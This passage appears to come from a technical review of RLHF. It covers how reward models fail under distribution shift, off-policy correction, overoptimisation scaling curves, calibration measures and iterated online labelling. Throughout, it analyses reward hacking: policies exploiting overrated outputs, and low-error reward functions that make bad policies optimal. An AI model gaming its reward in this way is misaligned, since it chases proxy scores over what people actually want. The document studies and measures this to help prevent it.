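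Higuchi and colleagues include a similar term in their bound for neural reward models. When the true reward has a simple quadratic peak and the labels supply the weights, the part due to the network's limited size and imperfectly learned features grows as λ^{1.75}. A wider network and better features reduce this part, but more samples for fitting the final layer do not.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of misspecification decision-dependent, because optimising the policy changes where the reward model must extrapolate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares the loop to adaptive data analysis, in which analysts choose each test after seeing the results of the previous one.

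### A worse fit can come with a lower loss

Ackermann and colleagues also bound the loss that developers would save on the current policy's pairs by correcting the fit. In the notation used here, the saving is at most the sum of

$$a=L_\pi(\hat r)-L_{\pi_0}(\hat r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad b=L_{\pi_0}(r_\pi)-L_\pi(r_\pi)$$

The definitions of the best fits don't imply that a and b are both positive whenever the two policies differ, although the paper claims they do. Those definitions compare two reward models on the same outputs, but a and b each compare one reward model on two sets of outputs, and one set may be easier.

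Suppose three outputs have lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 0.2 and 2.2, and the reward model is again a line. Leaving out pairs of identical outputs, almost all the starting policy's pairs contain the two shorter outputs, and almost all the current policy's pairs contain the two longer ones. The two shorter outputs have similar rewards, so people often disagree about which is better. Fitting the line to the starting policy's pairs gives a slope of 0.2 and a loss of 0.69. The same line has a loss of 0.62 on the new pairs, because people agree more about which output is better, so a is about −0.07. But a line with a slope of 2 would have a loss of 0.37 on the new pairs. The old reward model's loss has therefore fallen, even though it is now much higher than the best line's loss.

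With unlimited data, a + b cannot be negative, so the bound still holds. But a positive upper bound does not show that the saving is positive, and Ackermann and colleagues claim only that it may be. The example shows that a falling loss on new outputs is not evidence that the old fit is still good. It is more useful for a developer to compare the reward model with another one on the same outputs.

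### Low training error and high regret

With more data, a misspecified reward model's error on the starting policy's outputs settles at some level above zero. Ackermann and colleagues summarise *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that, under distribution shift, even a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret. Regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy.

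In one theorem of this kind, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bad policy has regret R, and the outputs it can produce have total probability at most ε in the training data. Then some reward function has a mean absolute error of at most ε on the training data but makes the bad policy optimal. One such function gives every output of the bad policy a score of 1 and every other output its true reward. Its scores are wrong only on outputs with total probability at most ε, and by at most 1. No policy can score higher than the bad policy, so an optimiser may choose the bad policy and incur regret R.

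A KL penalty doesn't prevent such failures. Dandapanthula and colleagues' formula shows that strong enough optimisation can make even very rare overrated outputs become most of what the policy produces.

A small mean error does limit regret, but the bound is too loose to be useful for text. For one prompt, if every possible output has probability at least p in the training data, a policy that is optimal for a reward model with mean error ε has regret at most ε/p. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ outputs of 50 tokens, so p is at most about 10⁻²³⁵.

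The theorem shows that harmful reward functions with low error exist, but not that training finds them, and a restricted family of reward functions may not contain the particular function used in the proof. Still, a developer who knows only a reward model's training error cannot rule out that the model is one of these harmful functions.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy for the shift error is to collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, which reuses the old comparisons with new weights. The loss on the current policy's pairs equals a weighted loss on the starting policy's pairs:

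$$L_\pi(r)=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[w\,\ell(r)\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on one comparison, y_w is the preferred output and y_l is the other. The probabilities of the prompt and of the person's choice are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and developers can compute w from the two language models alone. This method, called *importance weighting*, requires the starting policy to give some probability to everything the current policy can produce. Language models formally meet this requirement because they give every string a positive probability.

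Suppose that no weight exceeds W and no single loss exceeds C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model r̃ fitted to N weighted comparisons then satisfies

$$L_\pi(\tilde r)-L_\pi(r_\pi)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak R_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where ℜ_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random labels on N comparisons. For the families they have in mind it shrinks to zero as N grows. The shift error therefore disappears in the limit. What remains is the approximation error, which weighting does not touch.

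Both terms of the bound are proportional to the largest weight, W, so if W doubles, keeping the same guarantee typically requires four times as many comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 comparisons. With that many and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 0.69, the loss from a coin toss, once W times C passes about 135, even without the complexity term. Weights on text easily exceed that, because each is a product of ratios over all the tokens of two outputs. Even in the earlier example with only three outputs, a pair of B and C gets a weight of about 1,000 at λ = 2.

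Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a less pessimistic estimate in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They prove that estimating averages under one distribution from samples of another takes roughly e^{KL} samples, provided that the logarithm of the importance weight stays close to its mean. Some averages can't be estimated well with far fewer. A pair of independent outputs has twice the KL divergence of a single output, so 278,496 comparisons would be enough up to about 6 nats from the starting policy, roughly the distance of best-of-1,000 sampling. The KL axis in one of Ackermann and colleagues' plots extends to 80.

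In the length example, fitting a line at a mean of 50 words by reweighting the starting policy's summaries takes about e^{4.5}, or 90, labelled summaries. At a mean of 80 words, it takes on the order of e^{18}, or 66 million, though the theorem leaves a wide margin around that figure. Labelling 80-word summaries directly would make reweighting unnecessary.

It is also hard to tell when the sample is too small. The usual check estimates the variance from the weighted sample itself, which Chatterjee and Diaconis consider inherently unreliable. If the sample misses the rare outputs with enormous weights, the estimated variance can be low even though the sample is too small.

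Correct weights don't guarantee a good policy either, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose developers refit the line perfectly in each round and use the current policy as the next KL reference. Each round then multiplies the policy's difference from 50 words by 1 − λ/5. With λ = 5 the policy reaches 50 words in one round, but with λ = 10 it alternates between 20 and 80 words indefinitely.

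### What the experiments used

Ackermann and colleagues first tested full weights on a small problem, where the policy picks a point in a square and the true reward has many bumps. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units. Under standard training, its accuracy on the current policy's samples fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. When they refitted the reward model with full weights every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The starting policy's samples cover most of the square, so they give some information about almost every point the policy might pick.

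For language models, they brought the weights much closer to 1 by replacing each ratio w with w^η, where η = 0.001. A ratio of e^{100} then becomes a weight of 1.11. In the main runs they also changed the ratio's denominator from the starting policy's probability to a mixture of 90% starting policy and 10% current policy. This caps the ratio at 10 and the weight at about 1.0023. The weight can move further from 1 for pairs that the current policy has become much less likely to produce, and a ratio of e^{−100} gives a weight of about 0.90.

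They describe η = 0.001 without the mixture as roughly a geometric mean of the per-token ratios, given chatbot replies of 106 tokens. For a pair of such replies, a geometric mean would use an exponent of 1/212, which is nearly five times larger than 0.001, so their weights are even flatter than a geometric mean would make them.

For the exact policies π_λ, flattening the weights has the same effect as reducing the optimisation strength. Since π_λ is proportional to π₀e^{λr̂}, weighting π₀ by the ratio to the power η gives a distribution proportional to π₀e^{ηλr̂}. With η = 0.001, the fit is therefore correct for a policy trained at one thousandth of the actual strength. In the length example, a policy that averages 80 words would get a reward model fitted for one that averages 20.06 words, with a slope of 0.5988 instead of the correct −0.6.

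### How much of the gain comes from the weights

The method nevertheless worked well. In the main test, Pythia 1B, a small open language model, was trained to summarise Reddit posts, and the gold model compared its summaries with human-written references. Over three random seeds, the gold model preferred the PPO summaries to the references 62.9% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 71.4% with two stages of training and 73.6% with three, where each stage refits the reward model and then trains the policy on 100,000 samples. The two-stage runs therefore did better than PPO with 200,000 policy-training samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO. All three stages together took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

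Single runs with other models gave mostly similar results. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, another open model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% after three stages. With Pythia 2.8B it rose from 47.3% to 75.4%, although direct preference optimisation reached 64.8% and narrowly beat the two-stage version. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about 3 percentage points after three stages. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

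Each new stage changes more than the reward model's weights, however. It also makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and it resets the optimiser and PPO's value function, a network that predicts the expected score. Ackermann and colleagues separated some of these changes in runs with a single seed on the summarisation task:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
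| PPO with resets of the value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gains over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the standard deviation between seeds in the main experiment, which was 2.7 points for PPO and 2.9 for the two-stage method. Part of that spread comes from differences in starting models and datasets, which are the same for runs that share a seed. The three-stage method keeps a lead of 4.2 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, but this comparison still uses only one run of each method.

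Moving the reference helps a lot, even though under exact optimisation it only weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker penalties with a fixed reference and could not match their method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that training in stages with a moving reference gave reward-model scores in roughly the same range as training in one stage, but significantly higher true reward. The paper attributes the difference to training dynamics, which the exact formula leaves out.

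A comparison of different exponents bears more directly on the weights. Ackermann and colleagues ran the two-stage method with four values of η and no mixture, in a setting where PPO won 64.4% of the time:

| Exponent η | Weight for a ratio of e^{100} | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

With the mixture and η = 0.001, the win rate was 74.4%. Making the weights much stronger had no consistent effect, and the almost uniform weights did as well as any. Stronger weights may reduce the shift error and add an equal amount of noise, but it would be a coincidence for the two effects to cancel across a thirtyfold range of exponents. Shorter stages gave worse policies, although the theory requires a refit after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that the cause is the value function, which is inaccurate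 at the start of each stage.

Weighting examples may also do little for large networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a deep classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes. A network that can fit every example doesn't have to fit some less well in order to fit others better. Ackermann and colleagues' labels contain no random disagreement that would prevent such a fit, but their reward models may not have trained long enough to reach it.

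Refitting could also help without any weighting. Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons can make partly different random errors. A policy trained on one after the other, with a moving reference, is in effect trained on the sum of their scores, so some of the errors would average out. Ackermann and colleagues do not report a run that moves the reference and refits the reward model with equal weights (η = 0). Such a run would separate the effect of this averaging from the effect of the weights.

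## Measuring reward-model error as training proceeds

Win rates like those of Ackermann and colleagues measure the trained policy, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward model's error. To measure the error directly, researchers save copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training, sample outputs from each, and get true rewards for these outputs from people, a gold model or an answer key. They can summarise the errors in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same training run.

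### The gap between score and true reward

The simplest measure compares how much the mean score and the mean true reward have risen since training began:

$$G(\pi)=\big(\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\hat r]\big)-\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r^*]\big)$$

This is the growth in expected error. It is only meaningful if both rewards are on the same scale, because doubling every score would change the gap without changing how the reward model ranks outputs.

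The gap can grow without the policy getting worse, as the earlier case of independent noise shows. Gao and colleagues found another case when they added a KL penalty. At the same distance from the starting policy, the penalised policies scored higher than the unpenalised ones but had no measurably higher gold reward, so their gap was larger even though their outputs were about equally good.

Developers without a gold model can use a second reward model as a check. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one model and evaluated them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were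 more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may share failures, and they probably do, since both have the same form and were trained on the same kind of data. The check mainly detects sampling error, which differs between the halves.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

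$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

They found both formulas by trying different forms, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted gold reward up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the starting policy.

Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the gain runs out. For best-of-n, α is the slope at the start. Gold reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. Its α is easier to interpret as the gold reward at a KL divergence of 1 nat. The peak is at d = e^{α/β − 1}, so its position is very sensitive to β. For example, if α stays fixed and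 α/β rises from 3 to 4, the peak occurs at 7.4 times the KL divergence and is about twice as high.

The covariance formula from earlier helps to explain these shapes. Suppose that the scores and true rewards of the starting policy's outputs jointly follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_r̂ and σ_\*. Exact optimisation then leaves their covariance unchanged, and both means rise in a straight line:

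$$\mathbb E_\lambda[\hat r]-\mathbb E_0[\hat r]=\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\hat r}\,d,\qquad \mathbb E_\lambda[r^*]-\mathbb E_0[r^*]=\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma_*\,d$$

In this model β is zero. A positive β means the relation between score and true reward gets worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients similarly, attributing the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise, and most of β to the reward model's failures outside its training data. The curves alone don't establish that these failures account for most of β, because rare overrated outputs from the starting policy, like C in the earlier example, can also bend them.

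With 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of all sizes, while β fell as they grew. A larger reward model thus gave about the same gain at 1 nat but delayed the decline.

More data also raised gold reward, although the coefficients did not follow as clean a pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 (chance gives 0.693). Aouad and colleagues later found the cleaner relation between data and peak reward described above. The relation still held when they added random disagreement that changed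 33.6% of the labels, but they tested it only on samples from a fixed policy.

Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The optimisation method mattered more than policy size. For the same rise in proxy score, reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n, but it reached a higher peak.

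*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula's fitting error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate as d increases more clearly than they support the formula's logarithmic term.

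These curves are averages over many prompts, and scores on a single prompt are much less orderly. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 selected one about potholes, which scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, the correct answer, so its scores are ground truth only by definition.

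### Calibration at high scores

A reward model is calibrated if its scores correctly predict how often people will prefer one output to another. Bai and colleagues compared the predictions of the Bradley–Terry model with people's choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more often than predicted.

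Bai and colleagues report that their reward model becomes progressively less calibrated and less robust at higher scores, which they attribute to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring outputs. When crowdworkers compared successive policies, their ratings did not match the reward model's predictions, even though the policies did improve. These ratings are better evidence for the problem than the calibration plot that Bai and colleagues also cite. The plot shows accuracy against the difference between two scores, so it does not distinguish a pair of excellent outputs from a pair of poor ones with the same difference.

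Calibration is easier to track in mathematics, where an answer key can supply the true reward for every output. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics problems for 100 steps. A much larger model from their own company estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, and this estimate was the reward. They calibrated the larger model on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then froze it. They also graded all 25,600 training samples against an answer key, but did not use these grades in the reward.

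Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ten bins and averages the difference between predicted and actual success in each. It was 0.074 for their model and 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from its next-word predictions. The gap between reward and correctness stayed stable throughout training, but this was a fairly mild test because the policy's accuracy on a held-out benchmark rose only from 72.2% to 76.8%. A different choice of prompts can also worsen calibration. When they trained on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the mean predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct.

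A model can be well calibrated without being able to rank outputs. If it assigns every answer the policy's average success rate, its expected calibration error is zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also report the Brier score, which penalises such uninformative predictions. This score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), and it was 0.077 for their model and 0.106 for the other judge.

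### Measures that need no labels

Researchers can also track how the reward model's scores change. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at successive points in PPO training. The score differences within each pair became less spread out, and most were close to zero after training. Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward model gradually loses its ability to distinguish between responses, and they propose a method, MetaRM, to restore it.

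Their measurement can't show whether the reward model ranked the responses correctly, and the spread can shrink even with a perfect reward model. Suppose half of the starting policy's outputs have a true reward of 0, half have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them all exactly. The difference in reward between two random outputs then has a variance of 0.5. At λ = 3, about 95% of outputs have a reward of 1, and the variance falls to 0.09.

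Something like this may have happened in Dou and colleagues' experiments, where PPO made the policy's responses more alike in wording and meaning. An index of this similarity rose from 0.07 to 0.47 for harmlessness, from 0.04 to 0.29 for helpfulness and from 0.06 to 0.36 for summaries.

When scores bunch together, their level can suggest why. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) studies judges that grade responses against a list of criteria. When all responses to a prompt got the same grade, it was almost always because they all met every criterion. In that case, the grades can be correct and still give the policy nothing further to learn from.

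Another option is to compare the policy's scores with those of the training data. In an early version of their work, Bai and colleagues found that the policy's helpfulness scores fell well within the range of the comparison data, while its harmlessness scores were in the upper tail. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Consistent with this, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

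Reducing such a comparison to a single distance can add very little. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores is the average amount by which scores must move to turn one set into the other. For the exact policies π_λ on a single prompt, optimisation shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, so its distance from the starting distribution is the rise in the mean score. This distance can be the same for a perfect reward model as for a badly wrong one.

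### Which pairs to rank

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. It uses labels and does not depend on the scale of the scores. But it counts all mistakes equally, however serious, and, as the earlier examples showed, it depends on where the pairs come from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore reports two accuracies for each reward model, one on the initial policy's outputs and one on outputs from a public preference dataset.

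The source of the pairs affects how well accuracy predicts the results of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared several versions of ranking accuracy with the gain in true reward after training. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with the gain and was a much worse guide to choosing a reward model than accuracy on prompts from the training set.

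*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports similar limits after training policies with PPO against a range of reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, and dropped most when the reward model and the policy started from different base models. In that case, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. The experiment shows that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it is paired with, but it does not show whether the mismatched reward models ranked the policy's outputs wrongly.

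Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. Their reward models all came from one family and learned from the same source, which may be why validation loss predicted robustness so well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that give their verdict at once with judges that reason in writing first, and finds that higher accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily lead to better policies. Judges that answered at once produced the better peak policy in 7 of 8 matched settings, as scored by a gold model. The paper says different responses to policy-induced distribution shift could explain this, but does not claim to have shown it. The two kinds of judge also differed in training, and the gold model's preferences may change as the outputs change.

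### Harder pairs

Even if researchers always test the reward model on the current policy's outputs, its accuracy could fall for two reasons. It may have become less reliable on the new outputs, or the new pairs may be harder to rank because their true rewards are closer together.

Suppose that the true difference within a pair follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that the reward model's error on this difference follows an independent one with standard deviation s. The probability of a correct ranking is then

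$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\tau}{s}$$

where π is, for once, the number 3.14. If τ and s are equal, the accuracy is 75%. If training halves the differences in true reward and leaves the errors as large as before, the accuracy falls to 65%. With human labels it can fall even for a perfect reward model, because people disagree more about close pairs.

More similar outputs are not always harder to rank, however. The reward model may make nearly the same error on two nearly identical outputs, and the errors then largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If τ and s both halve, accuracy stays at 75%. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) even finds that reward models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the sampled responses were more diverse, apparently because the policy produced more unusual wrong answers.

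Bai and colleagues trained their final reward model on comparisons from their initial models, from best-of-n sampling with an early reward model, and from models trained with reinforcement learning. On held-out comparisons from these sources, it was 74%, 70% and 67% accurate, respectively. Because it had trained on all three kinds of data, the decline does not show that it had left its training data. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign that better outputs are harder to tell apart. In the formula above, a fall from 74% to 67% corresponds to a decrease of about 37% in τ/s.

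They also found that accuracy drops when both outputs in a pair have high scores, and they give three reasons. Judging sophisticated outputs may take more ability, high-quality outputs are rare in the training data, and two high-quality outputs tend to have similar scores. The shortage of data is a weakness of the reward model that more labels could fix, but pairs with similar true rewards would be hard for any reward model with errors of the same size.

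### Telling harder pairs from a worse reward model

With a gold model, researchers can match pairs by the difference in their gold scores. Let p₀(g) and p₁(g) be the shares of pairs with a gold difference of g before and after training, and let a₀(g) and a₁(g) be the reward model's accuracy on those pairs. The change in overall accuracy is then

$$A_1-A_0=\underbrace{\sum_g\big(p_1(g)-p_0(g)\big)\,a_0(g)}_{\text{change in the mix of pairs}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_1(g)\,\big(a_1(g)-a_0(g)\big)}_{\text{change at the same gold difference}}$$

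Suppose the reward model is 85% accurate on pairs with a large difference and 60% accurate on pairs with a small one. If the share of large-difference pairs falls from 60% to 20%, overall accuracy drops from 75% to 65%, and the second sum is zero. The method only works for differences that occur both before and after training, and it takes the gold model's scores as correct.

Pairs of outputs matched on true reward difference can still vary in difficulty for other reasons. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains reward models for robots from camera images, reports accuracy above 80% for true reward differences between 0.06 and 0.7, but lower accuracy for larger differences, which should be the easiest to judge. The paper attributes this to the expert policies in the test data, which began to act randomly once they had solved the task. It therefore makes sense to match the prompts and the kinds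 of output too.

An answer key makes matching easier, because every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer has the same difference in true reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor also divided the problems by difficulty, and their reward model ranked answers better than the other judge at every level. This is a fair comparison of two reward models, but to find out whether one reward model gets worse, researchers would have to compare its accuracy early and late in training at the same difficulty.

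Some studies instead compare policies trained with frozen and updated reward models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that true reward rose faster when the reward model was continually adapted to the policy's latest responses. This suggests that the frozen reward model gave poorer guidance, but it doesn't show whether that model ranked responses wrongly or scored them too similarly.

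A more direct design tests two reward models on the same pairs. Researchers label pairs from the trained policy, use some to fit a new reward model with the same architecture and number of comparisons as the old one, and test both models on the rest. Since the test pairs are equally hard for both models, a consistent advantage for the new one is evidence that the shift in the policy's outputs has made the old one less accurate. If both do equally badly, harder pairs are a likely reason, although a limitation of the shared architecture could produce the same result. The test requires new labels on the current policy's outputs, which developers also need to refit the reward model.

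## Refitting the reward model in rounds with new labels

Once developers have labels on the current policy's outputs, they can refit the reward model and train the policy again. Training changes the outputs again, so they repeat the procedure in rounds. With π₀ as the starting policy, round k has four steps:

1. Sample two outputs per prompt from the latest policy, π_{k−1}.
2. Ask labellers which output is better, and store their answers as dataset D_k.
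3. Fit a reward model r̂_k to D_k, perhaps together with earlier datasets.
4. Train a policy π_k on the scores of r̂_k, which stays frozen until the next round.

The first round is ordinary RLHF. Later rounds reduce the shift error because people label outputs much closer to those the reward model will score. Some mismatch always remains, since the labels in round k are for outputs from π_{k−1} and training then moves the policy to π_k. Shorter rounds narrow the mismatch but require developers to fit more reward models and wait for labels more often.

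### From video games to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of the loop continuously in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. While an agent trained on a reward predictor's scores, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the predictor kept learning from all their answers so far.

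Christiano and colleagues tested what the fresh comparisons contributed by also running a version that collected every comparison at the beginning of training. Simulated labellers that always preferred the clip with more true reward replaced people. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies never ended. The reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward, probably because an untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely wins a point.

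Ziegler and colleagues applied the loop to language models, refitting their reward model 19 times during training. Each time, they started again from the original language model, gave it a new last layer and trained it for one pass through all the labels collected so far. They gathered labels fastest at the start, and by halfway through training they had collected three quarters of the labels they would add to the initial batch.

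Fresh labels made no difference for continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to one trained with the same number of labels on the original model's outputs. The preference rate is given as 71% in the paper's introduction and 64% in its results table. For summaries of news articles, the rate was 65%. The style tasks needed only about 5,000 labels and the summaries used 60,000, which suggests that fresh labels matter more when the reward is harder to learn.

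A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped the whole continuous loop, and by the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches and keeping the reward model frozen between them, as in the four steps above.

Bai and colleagues used this form and called it "iterated online RLHF". In each round they added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so they collected comparisons from several checkpoints and earlier rounds at once.

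They also compared two policies that differed only in the data used to train their reward models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from their initial models. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, a third of them from the initial models, a third from best-of-n sampling and a third from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model, so the source of the comparisons mattered even when their number was fixed. But two thirds of the second dataset came from improved outputs, so the test can't separate the benefit of labelling a policy's own outputs from the benefit of labelling better outputs in general.

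Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the loop on a much larger scale. The developers collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive chat models. Before each round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of the latest model's outputs to keep the reward model accurate on them. They took the two outputs in each pair from different versions of the model to keep the pairs varied.

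The third of these models got worse at writing rhyming poems after the developers fine-tuned it only on high-scoring outputs from the previous version. They say that adding the best outputs from all earlier versions solved the problem, but they give no figures. These outputs were training data for the policy, but refitting the reward model involves the same choice between recent and older data.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

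Recent sources disagree about whether reward models are usually refitted with new labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) states that most implementations still collect comparisons once, from fixed policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* states that production systems rarely stop after a single pass and instead update their reward models repeatedly. Both may be right, since the first claim rests on published research and the second is about commercial products. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) noted that the data and training details of the best-known iterated systems were not fully public.

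*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After deploying a version, Meta collects conversations with it, has annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they are, and trains new reward models before training the next version. Some of the alternatives come from a pool of policies and others from prompting a model to rewrite a reply, so the comparisons are only partly on-policy.

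In week-long trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. But each version came from a development cycle that also added new fine-tuning data, so the trials do not show how much of the gain came from refitting the reward model.

Other developers still use a frozen reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chatbot, uses an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters and collects no new human labels. The policy trains on its own current outputs, but nobody checks the reward model's scores for those outputs against human judgement during training.

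*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several schedules for training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to simulate human choices. In each round, the "periodic" method collects 25,600 choices, fits a new reward model to all the choices so far and trains a new policy from the starting policy. This did much better than collecting all the choices between responses from the starting policy. Shorter rounds helped more, but training so many models from scratch became impractical.

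They therefore also tried updating the existing reward model and policy after every 64 choices. Their best method samples 16 responses to each prompt and asks for a comparison of the two on which 100 small reward predictors disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the result of more than 200,000 choices collected from the starting policy. (Christiano and colleagues had also chosen comparisons by disagreement, with only three predictors, and found that it made some tasks worse.)

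### Four rounds under controlled conditions

A developer who works in rounds has to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied three such decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to fit | the newest only; a sample from every round; all of them |
| Which reward model to optimise | the newest; the average score of all; the lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights |
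| Which policy to train from | the starting policy; the previous policy; a mixture of weights |

Wolf and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for testing RLHF with simulated labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the true reward. Each of the four rounds began with 1,000 new comparisons and ended with 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they measured proxy and gold scores on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most methods with eight random seeds, but used four for the method that used only the newest comparisons and always began from the starting policy.

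The KL penalty was very weak, with β = 0.0001. It subtracted only 0.02 points from the score of a policy 200 nats from the starting policy, so how far the policy moved depended more on the number of training steps than on the penalty. In the first round this led to severe overoptimisation, with the gold score falling sharply to below zero beyond about 200 nats.

(That is a long way from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues' policies typically stayed below 100 nats, with a much larger model. But replies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments could have up to 256 tokens, and 200 nats spread over a reply of that length is less than one nat per token.)

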